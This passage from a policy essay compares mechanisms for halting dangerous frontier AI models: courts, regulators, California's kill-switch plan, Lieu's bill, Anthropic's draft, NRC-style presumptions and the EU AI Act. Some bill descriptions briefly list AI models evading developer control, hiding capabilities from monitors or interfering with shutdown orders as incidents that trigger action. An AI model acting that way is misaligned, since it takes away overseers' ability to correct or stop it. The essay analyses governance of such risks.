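| Decision-maker | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Days, if it may act before a hearing | Good, if it can hire specialists | Moderate | To courts and the legislature |
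| Court | Hours to months, but only once somebody sues | Borrowed from witnesses | High | Public reasons and appeals |
| Expert panel | Depends on how often it meets | High | Depends on members' ties to industry | Low, unless others can overrule it |
| Elected official | Potentially hours | Borrowed from advisers | Low | To voters |

Courts can act faster than their reputation suggests. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours in an urgent case, and because federal judges hold office for life, neither a company nor a president can easily punish them for it. Their greater weakness is that they can't open a case themselves and must rely on others to bring them evidence.

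Expert panels usually only advise, as the EU's scientific panel on AI does. A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission that could delay some expansions of a model's capabilities and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. Such a body could interpret a test report better than a judge. But the field is small, and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

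Elected officials and their appointees can act overnight. Voters can remove the elected ones, but only every few years, and they weigh many other issues when they vote. These officials are also the most likely to reward friends and punish critics. The Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, so even if the June controls were justified, the company had reason to suspect retaliation.

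A law can combine several decision-makers, and the order in which they act matters. Suppose an evaluator, a regulator and a judge would each independently support a halt 60% of the time when it is warranted and 10% of the time when it isn't. If all three must agree, they support a halt about 22% of the time when it is warranted (0.6³) and 0.1% of the time when it isn't. If the regulator can act alone, the figures are 60% and 10%. In the earlier game, the developer bought safeguards only if the chance of escalation without them exceeded the chance with them by more than 30 percentage points. The gap is 50 points with a single regulator and about 21 with three approvals, so the developer buys safeguards only in the first case.

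These numbers understate the chance that all three approvals are granted, because a judge who has read an evaluator's alarming report is more likely to agree with it. They also don't account for later review, which would correct some of the single regulator's mistakes. Still, each approval required before a halt adds another opportunity for forbearance.

### Three American proposals

Three US proposals from 2026 would leave the decision to halt a model to a person. None was law when California published its plan on November 18.

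| | Anthropic's draft | California's plan | Lieu's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| On what evidence | An imminent risk of very large harm | A grave danger that the company can't or won't contain | A listed incident that has already happened |
| Time allowed for reporting | 72 hours after an evaluator finishes its assessment | 48 hours, or 24 if catastrophe is imminent | 15 days after the company learns of an incident |
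| During a dispute | The model stays in use until the judge orders otherwise | The order stays in force | The order stays in force |

The reporting deadlines are only part of the delay. As far as their published descriptions show, none of the three limits how long the first decision may take.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill, based on the "Advanced AI Framework" it had published in June. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would report it to Commerce, which could then ask a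 judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend it.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Critics consider these thresholds high, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, wrote them. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that none of the recent incidents caused harm on that scale.

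The comparison with past incidents is slightly unfair, because the draft concerns the *risk* of such harm. An escape that hurt nobody could count if it showed that much worse was about to happen. "Imminent" may be the harder condition to meet. A model that can help make a biological weapon might be on sale for months before anyone tries to use it that way, and a judge could reasonably find that no particular attack was imminent. Google's alert threshold is meant to prompt action well before an attack is imminent. Anthropic's draft therefore treats suspension as a last resort and provides little basis for suspending a model on an early warning, although its testing and reporting duties apply earlier.

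Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The two use nearly the same casualty and damage figures, but Anthropic's draft lets the model keep running while the Commerce Department tries to persuade a judge, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act without going to court first. The Secretary can issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary determination. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court, but the model can be out of use in the meantime. Commerce carries the burden of proof under both proposals.

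*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that even the FRONTIER Act would let the government learn a lot but act only on very large dangers. Developers would have to report a loss of control that harmed nobody, but that report alone would not justify an order. The objection applies at least as strongly to Anthropic's draft.

Anthropic has defended the contents in general terms. A spokesperson called them "sensible policies" and said they would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The company could argue more specifically, from its own experience in June, that a judge would have required Commerce to produce evidence before cutting off its customers for nearly three weeks. That is a fair point about independence, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it, having just lost access to its own market.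 Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic also objected to a standing injunction power for Commerce in a rival Senate bill and pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks.

On November 5, the law firm Baker Botts still called the text "an early, private draft" in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

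### California's shutdown plan

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a panel of experts and asked it to consider a shutoff for dangerous models, but he did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Its four members included Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory design for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. The panel recommended giving state officials the power to order an immediate shutdown.

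California's AI kill switch would be a backstop for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the developer has the first responsibility to act. The state steps in only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, if the developer can't or won't act. The company can then go to court, but it must obey the order in the meantime.

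The panel wants state-licensed auditors to test models throughout training, development and deployment, so officials would not have to rely on the company's word. It also suggests that the state consider assigning the auditors itself, since auditors may feel pressure to stay on good terms with companies that choose them.

Officials could use a second proposed power before any emergency. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state could cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they devote to automating AI development. That figure could serve as a warning threshold, but the panel proposed letting officials act on it instead of setting a number that would trigger the cap.

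The most practical objection is that a model is hard to disable once it runs on outside servers, as the panel concedes in its own report. The panel wants developers to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and wants independent experts to test these procedures regularly. That would help with a model that its developer hosts, but would do little about copies on the private computers of people who have downloaded the weights.

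Federal law could also undercut the plan. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Summaries of the two bills don't list emergency shutdowns among the rules they would override, so that power might survive. But officials would lose the state audits and reports they were supposed to use to decide when to order a shutdown. In its June framework, Anthropic had asked for "surgical" preemption that left other subjects to the states, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's approach or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

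These are recommendations, and the legislature could not take up new bills until December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation.

### Lieu's bill

Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran on July 23, 2026. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems above its compute threshold and offer those systems to others. They would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order them to use that ability.

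Before giving that order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A test result showing that a model *could* kill thousands of people would not be enough. The bill is narrower in this respect than Anthropic's draft, which addresses future harm, but much broader in others. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage are enough if the model's conduct was unintended, and some incidents require no damage, such as a model hiding a capability from a monitoring system or interfering with an order to shut it down. The response must be proportionate to the incident. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $20 million a day.

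The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Secretary has five days to answer a request for reconsideration, and silence counts as a refusal.

The appeal is quick, but a company would have 15 days to report an incident, whereas the House text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows 72 hours. During those 15 days, the Secretary may not know that there is anything to decide.

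The sponsors' case rests on the need for some shutdown power. Lieu argued on August 6 that advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies and that Congress had to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). His argument supports giving somebody the power, but it doesn't answer the objection that the exclusion for testing could keep the Secretary from using it in such a case. By mid-October Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections.

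The bills also differ in what happens when an official does nothing. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays on the market if Commerce never goes to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lapses unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. Lieu's bill sets no expiry date for orders, so once the Secretary has issued one, the model stays switched off if the Secretary does nothing further.

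## The case for presuming escalation unless it is rebutted

Under a rebuttable presumption, the heavier duty applies if officials do nothing. People who favour this design accept Kydland and Prescott's point that a regulator with discretion will often forbear. They also accept that a fixed score will sometimes be wrong about a model. So they would keep the commitment but make it possible, though difficult, to depart from it, since the presumption would otherwise amount to either an automatic trigger or discretion with more paperwork.

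### Overriding a rule at a price

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a commitment to low inflation that a government can override at a fixed cost. The government wants low inflation but is tempted to create more whenever that would boost employment, so it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Average inflation falls, but such a banker does too little about a severe slump. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker at that fixed cost.

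A stripped-down version shows how the cost works. Let r be the policy that the commitment calls for and b the policy that would be best in the circumstances, and suppose that the harm from the wrong policy is the square of the gap between them. If an override costs c, the government overrides only when

(r − b)² > c

If the cost c is 4, the government tolerates any gap up to 2, and if c is 9, any gap up to 3. The gap is small in ordinary times, so the commitment holds. The best cost in Lohmann's model lies between zero, where the government would give in to every small temptation, and infinity, where it couldn't respond to a catastrophe.

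In the model in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003), the government never dismisses the central banker, who in an extreme case gives way just enough to keep the job. A fixed test score can't adjust like this, so if AI obligations were presumed to escalate, someone would have to actually grant exemptions.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier game between a developer and a regulator. In that game, escalation raised the regulator's payoff by 3 and lowered it by 4, a net loss of 1, so the regulator did not escalate and the developer bought no safeguards. Suppose instead that the duty applies by default and that granting an exemption lowers the regulator's payoff by *k*. The regulator gets −1 if it lets the duty apply and −*k* if it grants the exemption, so it lets the duty apply whenever *k* is above 1. The developer foresees this and buys the safeguards.

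Suppose instead that *k* is 2 and that escalation would do damage of 9 because hospitals have come to depend on the model. The regulator would lose 6 by letting the duty apply and only 2 by granting an exemption, so it grants one. In general, it exempts a model when the damage from escalating exceeds 3 + *k*. Even with such exemptions, the developer buys safeguards as long as it expects an exemption less than 70% of the time.

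The developer can influence the amount of disruption. If it signs up hospitals quickly, it may raise the figure from 4 to 9 and so earn its own exemption, much like the people who build on the flood plain. A presumption therefore shouldn't count disruption that the developer caused after it knew its model was close to the threshold.

Politicians can abolish an institution as easily as they created it, so in Lohmann's view a commitment holds only if some audience watches it and can punish a breach. Voters can punish severely but rarely know enough to tell a justified departure from an unjustified one, while specialists can tell the difference but have less power. From 1973 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, announced a yearly target for the money supply and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to a small circle of experts, who accepted the explanations, and its reputation didn't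 suffer.

For AI exemptions, that audience might include evaluators, specialist journalists and legislators' staff. Rival developers would probably watch most closely, because they would bear a duty that a competitor had escaped. Lohmann doubts that international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund have audiences with enough knowledge, interest and power to do this. If she is right, an override would provoke less backlash under an agreement between states than under a national law.

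### The terms of a presumption

Two laws could both presume escalation and yet work in opposite ways, because so much depends on the procedure for rebuttal.

The developer usually bears the burden of proof, and the rule has to specify what it must prove. It might have to show that the score was wrong, for instance because the tasks had leaked. A more generous rule would also let the developer show that the score was right but overstated the danger, or that safeguards had dealt with it. The most generous would let it argue that the duty costs too much, which reopens the question the commitment was supposed to settle. Putting the burden on the developer makes some sense, because it knows its model best and then has a reason to hand over evidence. Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act leave the burden with the Commerce Department instead.

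The word "presumed" could place either of two burdens on the developer. The developer may have to persuade the decision-maker that escalation is unwarranted, or may only have to produce some evidence against it, after which the other side must prove its case in the usual way. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally imposes only the second burden. A drafter who wants the developer to have to persuade the decision-maker should say so in the rule.

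A developer that has to rebut the presumption can still choose which evidence to submit. Suppose a retest wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, a developer that may retest five times and submit the best result has a 67% chance of clearing the model (1 − 0.8⁵). The remedy is to require developers to register every retest in advance and submit all the results.

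How sure should the decision-maker be before granting an exemption? Let *s* be the probability that the model is safe, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. Escalating does expected harm of *s*F, and exempting the model does expected harm of (1 − *s*)M, so an exemption is right only if

*s* > M / (M + F)

If wrongly sparing a model a duty is nine times as bad as wrongly imposing it, the decision-maker should be 90% sure that the duty is unnecessary before waiving it. The heaviest duties don't necessarily need the strictest standard. Suppose that wrongly sparing a model an outside evaluation does 9 units of harm and wrongly imposing one does 1, while the figures for a halt are 90 and 30. The standard is then 90% for the evaluation but only 75% for the halt, because a mistaken halt does so much more harm than a mistaken evaluation.

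Both the developer and whoever decides need a deadline. Thirty days might be enough to run a fresh test but not to study how a model would perform in a real attack. A much longer period would often outlast the model, given how quickly Google's models became too capable for its first hacking test.

It also matters who decides whether the presumption has been rebutted. A laboratory reviewing its own finding would have to admit a mistake to overturn it, and a body that draws its members from the industry might be too sympathetic. The decision-maker's rank also affects how hard it is to get an exemption. A junior official can grant ten exemptions without anyone noticing, but that is much harder if the head of the agency has to sign each one.

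More developers will ask for a review if the duty is suspended while the review is pending. Suppose a halt costs a developer $1 million a day and a review takes 30 days. If the review suspends the halt, even a hopeless application saves the developer $30 million, so every developer will apply. If the halt stays in force, only developers with a real chance of winning have much reason to apply, but even one with an excellent case may lose $30 million during the review.

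If the developer says nothing, the duty stays. Drafters also have to provide for a decision-maker that misses its own deadline, in which case the rule can either leave the duty in place or grant the exemption. Lieu's bill leaves the duty in place. Some EU penalties for excessive budget deficits similarly take effect unless governments vote to stop them. Granting the exemption by default lets an understaffed or timid panel exempt a model without making a decision.

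Finally, the decision-maker may or may not have to publish its reasons. On Lohmann's account, secrecy removes most of the deterrent to granting an exemption, because no audience can punish an exemption it never hears of. Some details of a model's hacking or biological abilities should stay secret, but the decision-maker could publish the score, the ground for the exemption and the names of those who approved it.

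### Strict and lax terms in the three-tier agreement

These two versions of the invented agreement both contain a presumption:

| | Strict version | Lax version |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | The model doesn't pose the risk | The score is open to doubt |
| Standard | 90% probability | Some credible evidence |
| Time to apply | 30 days | 30 days, renewable |
| Who decides | Two-thirds of the panel | The panel's chair |
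| Duty during review | In force | Suspended |
| No decision within 30 days of the application | Duty stays | Exemption granted |
| Reasons | Published | Confidential |

Suppose the developer of the model that scored 63 suspects that some of the tasks leaked. Under the strict version, the outside evaluators start work at once. The developer asks the accredited laboratory to run 100 fresh tasks, and the model solves 52. The panel considers this result and the evaluators' findings so far, grants the exemption on day 25 and publishes its reasons. By then the evaluators have worked for 25 days on a false alarm. If the model had solved 61 of the fresh tasks, the evaluation would have continued.

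Under the lax version, the developer's own staff write a memo pointing out that ten of the tasks appear on a public website, but they don't show that the model saw them. The evaluation is halted before it starts. The chair is busy, and 30 days later the exemption takes effect even though nobody has read the memo. With a purely discretionary trigger and a panel that didn't act, the developer would still have avoided the evaluation, but it wouldn't have had an official exemption to show its customers.

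When the next version scores 82, which triggers a halt, neither set of terms works well. The strict terms cut off thousands of firms immediately, and they may wait weeks for service to return even if the score was wrong. The lax terms keep the model in service during the review, and permanently if another 30 days pass without a decision. A better arrangement would bar new customers at once and give the panel five days to hear the developer, with a full halt on the sixth day unless the panel had voted against it. Escalation would still be the default, but existing users would keep their service until after a hearing. This suits dangers that take time to develop, but five days could be too long if a model was already helping people break into power grids.

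### Discretion that can only add duties

A different compromise, *one-way discretion*, lets officials add to the automatic duties but never reduce them. In the invented agreement, a panel could order an outside evaluation of a model that scored 59, but couldn't excuse one that scored 63 from the automatic duties. The panel could also act against developers that aim just below the threshold, and against dangers that the test doesn't measure.

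One-way discretion does nothing about false alarms, so it suits duties to run evaluations better than duties to halt. It also leaves room for favouritism, since an official could impose extra duties on a company that had fallen out with the government. These extra duties therefore need the same reasons and hearings as any other discretionary order, even if the automatic duties don't.

### Automatic light duties and a decision on heavy ones

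A law can also make lighter duties such as notification and testing automatic but require a human decision for any halt. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards gives some support for this split. Notification and testing also produce the evidence officials need to decide on a halt.

However, officials are most tempted not to impose the heaviest duties, which this arrangement leaves to their discretion. The automatic part still helps. In the earlier game, escalation cost the developer 10 in all. If 1 of that is automatic and officials impose the other 9 with probability *p*, going without safeguards costs 1 + 9*p* on average. Safeguards cost 3, so the developer adopts them if *p* is above 22%, compared with 30% when all the duties are discretionary.

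### Indicators that officials must answer

Bank regulators use a looser arrangement called *guided discretion*, under which officials have to respond publicly to an indicator but don't have to follow it. They apply it to the countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. The indicator is the *credit-to-GDP gap*, which is total lending to households and businesses as a share of the country's annual output, minus the long-run trend of that share. If lending is 150% of output and the trend is 140%, the gap is 10 percentage points, a sign that borrowing may have grown faster than the economy can support.

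A wide credit-to-GDP gap favours a larger capital buffer for banks. But it may also mean that the country is developing a healthier financial system and that more people can get a mortgage. The regulator keeps the final say because the gap alone doesn't show whether the growth in credit is risky or healthy.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes an AI counterpart. It concerns models that laboratories use internally, often before anyone outside has seen them. Its Capability Surge Index would track how fast the most important laboratories' "effective compute-at-risk" is growing. For a model *m*, this is

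ECAR(*m*) = C(*m*) × A(*m*) × R(*m*)

where C is effective training compute, A is how autonomously the model can act, and R is how many users and systems it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. A model with C = 10²⁶, A = 0.5 and R = 0.4 has an ECAR of 2 × 10²⁵. If its developer gives it more tools and connects it to more systems, so that A rises to 0.8 and R to 0.5, its ECAR doubles without any further training.

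The index would also include benchmark trends and any cases of a model crossing a dangerous-capability threshold its laboratory had declared beforehand. When the index rose, a government coordinator would have to publish a reasoned decision on whether to tighten requirements such as network isolation, limits on tools, independent audits and slower deployment. The index would measure change over weeks to a few quarters, whereas credit cycles take years. Mehta wants the requirements to relax again when progress slows, partly because he thinks a system that can loosen would last longer politically than one that can only tighten.

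In his formula, Mehta scores A and R relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used models. If every laboratory's models became twice as autonomous at the same time, their scores for A wouldn't change, and this part of the index would reflect only the growth in compute. The change might show up in the benchmark trends, but the index would then depend on them exactly when autonomy was growing fastest across the industry.

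Mehta acknowledges other limits of the comparison with banking. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but no comparable accounts exist for a model's capabilities. Investors don't continually reprice a laboratory's risk, and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure. He accepts that such an index could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than it is, and he proposes testing it in exercises first.

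In the earlier game, under both guided discretion and a presumption, the regulator escalates if explaining a refusal would reduce its payoff by more than 1. The designs differ when the regulator ignores its job altogether, because the duty stays in force under a presumption, whereas under guided discretion the developer has no new duty and the public gets no response to the indicator. Mehta partly fills this gap with an automatic element, under which a model that crosses a declared danger threshold could face tighter controls immediately.

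### The Action Matrix for nuclear plants

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a system that allows departures from the default response but attaches a burden to them. It rates inspection findings and performance indicators at each nuclear plant as Green, White, Yellow or Red, in order of increasing risk. It then uses these ratings to place the plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix, each with its own response. Under NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the current chapter of its inspection manual, a plant with only Green ratings stays in Column 1 and gets ordinary inspections. White ratings generally put it in Column 2 and bring an extra inspection, and one Yellow puts it in Column 3. Two Yellows or one Red put it in Column 4, which brings a much broader inspection, and a plant in Column 5 is not allowed to operate.

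NRC staff may depart from the prescribed response, upwards or downwards, only in "rare instances". The regional office must write a memorandum setting out the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires, the alternative it proposes and its reasons. A senior director must agree, and then the agency's top staff official, the Executive Director for Operations, must approve the departure and inform the commissioners. NRC publishes the signed memorandum. Staff must also study what made the departure necessary and whether the guidance should change.

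Two other features would suit an AI agreement. A departure changes the response but shouldn't change the plant's column, so the bad result remains on record. A plant also stays in the heavier column until it passes the extra inspection, even if the indicator that put it there has returned to Green.

The matrix also treats lighter and heavier measures differently. Column 4 requires the broad inspection and a letter recording what the operator has promised to do. Officials must consider orders, including an order to shut down, but don't have to issue them.

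The NRC's own regional office, not the plant's operator, makes the case for departing from the matrix, so the matrix isn't quite a rebuttable presumption in the legal sense. It is closer to Lohmann's model, in which the government itself accepts a loss to override the commitment.

### Exemptions that become routine

The main objection to a presumption is that rebuttal becomes routine. A panel grants one exemption in a sympathetic case, and the next developer cites it as a precedent. By the twentieth exemption, the audience has stopped watching, so the penalty *k* for rebutting the presumption shrinks with each exemption. Once *k* drops below 1 in the game, the presumption works no better than discretion.

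Expecting an exemption can also make it easier to justify. A developer that counts on one won't prepare safeguards, and its customers won't arrange alternatives. When the model crosses the threshold, escalation will then do more damage than if everyone had expected it. Economists have described the same problem in currency pegs with an escape clause. If traders expect a devaluation, defending the peg becomes more expensive, until the government devalues.

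The NRC's experience is mildly reassuring. NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* lists 23 departures from the matrix between 2000 and early 2021, including renewals, in an industry of about 100 reactors. Seventeen increased oversight, which one-way discretion would have allowed, and six reduced it. Many of the increases dealt with problems the matrix didn't cover. At Indian Point, near New York City, the NRC added oversight in 2005, partly because of contaminated groundwater, and renewed it three times.

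Although there were only six reductions, they are worrying because five of them spared a plant the Column 4 response, which is the most severe short of a ban on operating and which only a minority of plants ever came close to facing. Some reductions were clearly reasonable. In 2006 the Waterford 3 plant in Louisiana had a Red and a Yellow indicator, but the NRC concluded that the actual risk was Green and responded accordingly. Rebuttal is meant to correct false alarms like this one. But in 2010 the NRC kept the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama out of Column 4 partly because the agency's inspectors had too much other work, which had nothing to do with the plant's safety. An AI panel that was short of evaluators would be tempted to do the same.

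Drafters can try to make exemptions harder to obtain the more they are used. Every exemption could expire after a few months and cover only the model version that the developer tested. A second exemption for the same developer could require a larger majority, and a set number of exemptions in a year could trigger a public review of the threshold. After several departures from its manual for plants that were coming out of heavy oversight, the NRC's reviews led it to rewrite the manual so that staff could continue some extra checks without special approval.

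However, the NRC's count of departures is low partly because there are other ways to avoid a heavier response. Operators can dispute the colour of a finding before it enters the matrix, and the NRC has a separate procedure for appeals. A division director can also exclude certain old design faults from the calculation if the operator found them through its own voluntary effort, and this doesn't count as a departure. This exception usefully rewards operators for looking for faults, and an AI regulator might want something similar for developers that report a dangerous capability themselves.

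The NRC can also change the matrix. Three White ratings in one broad area of performance used to put a plant in Column 3, and repeated trouble in the same area could put it in Column 4. The criteria in force since May 2026 include neither rule, and a White finding that the operator itself identified no longer moves a plant out of Column 1. The NRC may have good technical grounds for these changes, but they lighten the response for many plants at once, without a memorandum for each. If an AI law makes individual exemptions hard to get, developers will seek changes to the test, the finding or the threshold instead, unless the law makes those comparably hard to get.

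## How the EU AI Act combines a presumption with official designation

The EU's AI Act is the main law in force that uses a presumption to decide which AI models carry heavier duties. It also lets officials impose the same duties on a model that the presumption misses, which is called *designation*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs both processes through its AI Office.

The Act covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. A *provider*, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, normally has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model counts as one "with systemic risk", the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the provider must also test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious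 incidents, and protect it against theft.

The Commission has to make a separate decision to take a model off the market, and none of these duties does that by itself. This is the split described earlier between light duties that apply automatically and heavy ones that require a human decision.

### Crossing 10²⁵ operations

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the amended text as of July 27, 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because officials would need a long time to establish whether every model has them, the Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), although compute is only a proxy for risk.

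A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of *tokens* (fragments of text) in the training data. If a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, training will take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption will apply.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this duty can arise before the model exists. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main training run starts. The notification must give the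 estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

A developer that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep counting the operations it uses. Training on only 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the developer would not have to submit a notification. But the guidelines treat all the developer's later work on the model as part of the same lifecycle, so further training with another 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations would take the model over the threshold.

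This makes the trigger harder to manipulate than a capability test, because the provider can't postpone the result by testing later or withholding tools. However, the provider makes the estimate itself. If the Commission discovers a model it should have been notified about, it can designate the model and fine the provider. The heavier duties then apply from the date the model met the condition.

### Arguing that a model is exceptional

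When a provider notifies the European Commission that its model meets the threshold, it may also argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The most obvious argument is that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, perhaps because training went badly or because the model does only a narrow range of things well. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tools.

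A provider may also accept that its model is highly capable but argue that the model still presents no systemic risk. It can't base this argument on its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties. If safeguards counted, almost every large developer could describe some and easily avoid those duties.

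The burden of proof falls on the provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version gives more detail on how to contest a classification. It refers to a "burden of adducing evidence", which could mean only the lighter of the two burdens described earlier, producing some evidence. The rest of the procedure suggests the heavier one. Article 52 refers to the provider *demonstrating* that the model presents no systemic risks, and the Commission will consider whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider that only raised a reasonable doubt would probably lose.

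Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and hear its reply. The Commission must also give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps.

All the heavier duties apply during the review, since under the guidelines presenting arguments "does not suspend" them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider of its decision. If it rejects them, the provider has owed the duties since its model met the condition.

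Suppose the developer in the example notifies the Commission on March 15, its training run passes 10²⁵ operations on May 10, and the Commission accepts its arguments on August 1. The developer must meet the heavier duties for 83 days, even though it was right. If the Commission had accepted the arguments in April, the duties would apparently never have begun, so a provider with a good case gains by notifying early. If the Commission never answers, the duties continue.

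These are close to the strict terms in the invented agreement, which worked better for an evaluation than for a halt.

After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the decision turns out to have relied on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

The Act has no similar provision for a model that falls behind newer ones. The Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", and it expects that standard to rise. A model at the frontier in 2025 may be ordinary by 2028. But Article 52 lets providers contest the presumption only with their notification, and it allows later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated.

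The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could therefore dispute the Commission's position on what duties apply during review. Such a challenge would be hard to win, because under Article 51 the classification applies once a model meets the condition, whether or not anyone has confirmed it.

### Designation and the scientific panel

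The Commission may also designate a model that it finds equivalent to the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact, however little compute was used to train it. This lets the EU apply the stricter obligations to small but dangerous models. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert* from the Act's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must state the facts and its reasons in the alert.

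An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel's members, under the rules reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that is 31 votes, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The official text on EUR-Lex justifies this requirement by the consequences an alert could have for the provider. The panel needs the support of only a third of its members to request documents from a provider, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, but the AI Office can refuse the request.

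Even a unanimous alert imposes no duty on the provider. The Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter and "may" designate the model. Article 90 sets no deadline for a response and doesn't require the Commission to explain inaction publicly, whereas bank regulators under guided discretion must at least respond to their indicator.

The Commission can designate a model on its own even if the panel fails to reach 31 votes, so the panel's vote is not an extra approval like those that made escalation so unlikely in the earlier example with an evaluator, a regulator and a judge. The panel can alert the Commission to a danger, which makes it harder for the Commission to claim ignorance.

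The two routes differ most in what happens when officials do nothing:

| | Presumption | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the duties | More than 10²⁵ operations | A Commission decision |
| When they begin | When the model meets the threshold | When the Commission informs the provider |
| When the provider can seek release | With its notification | After six months, on new grounds |
| If the Commission does nothing | The duties apply | No heavier duties apply |

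Above the threshold, then, forbearance by the Commission leaves a model under the heavier duties. Below it, forbearance leaves the model free of them.

### The record up to November 2026

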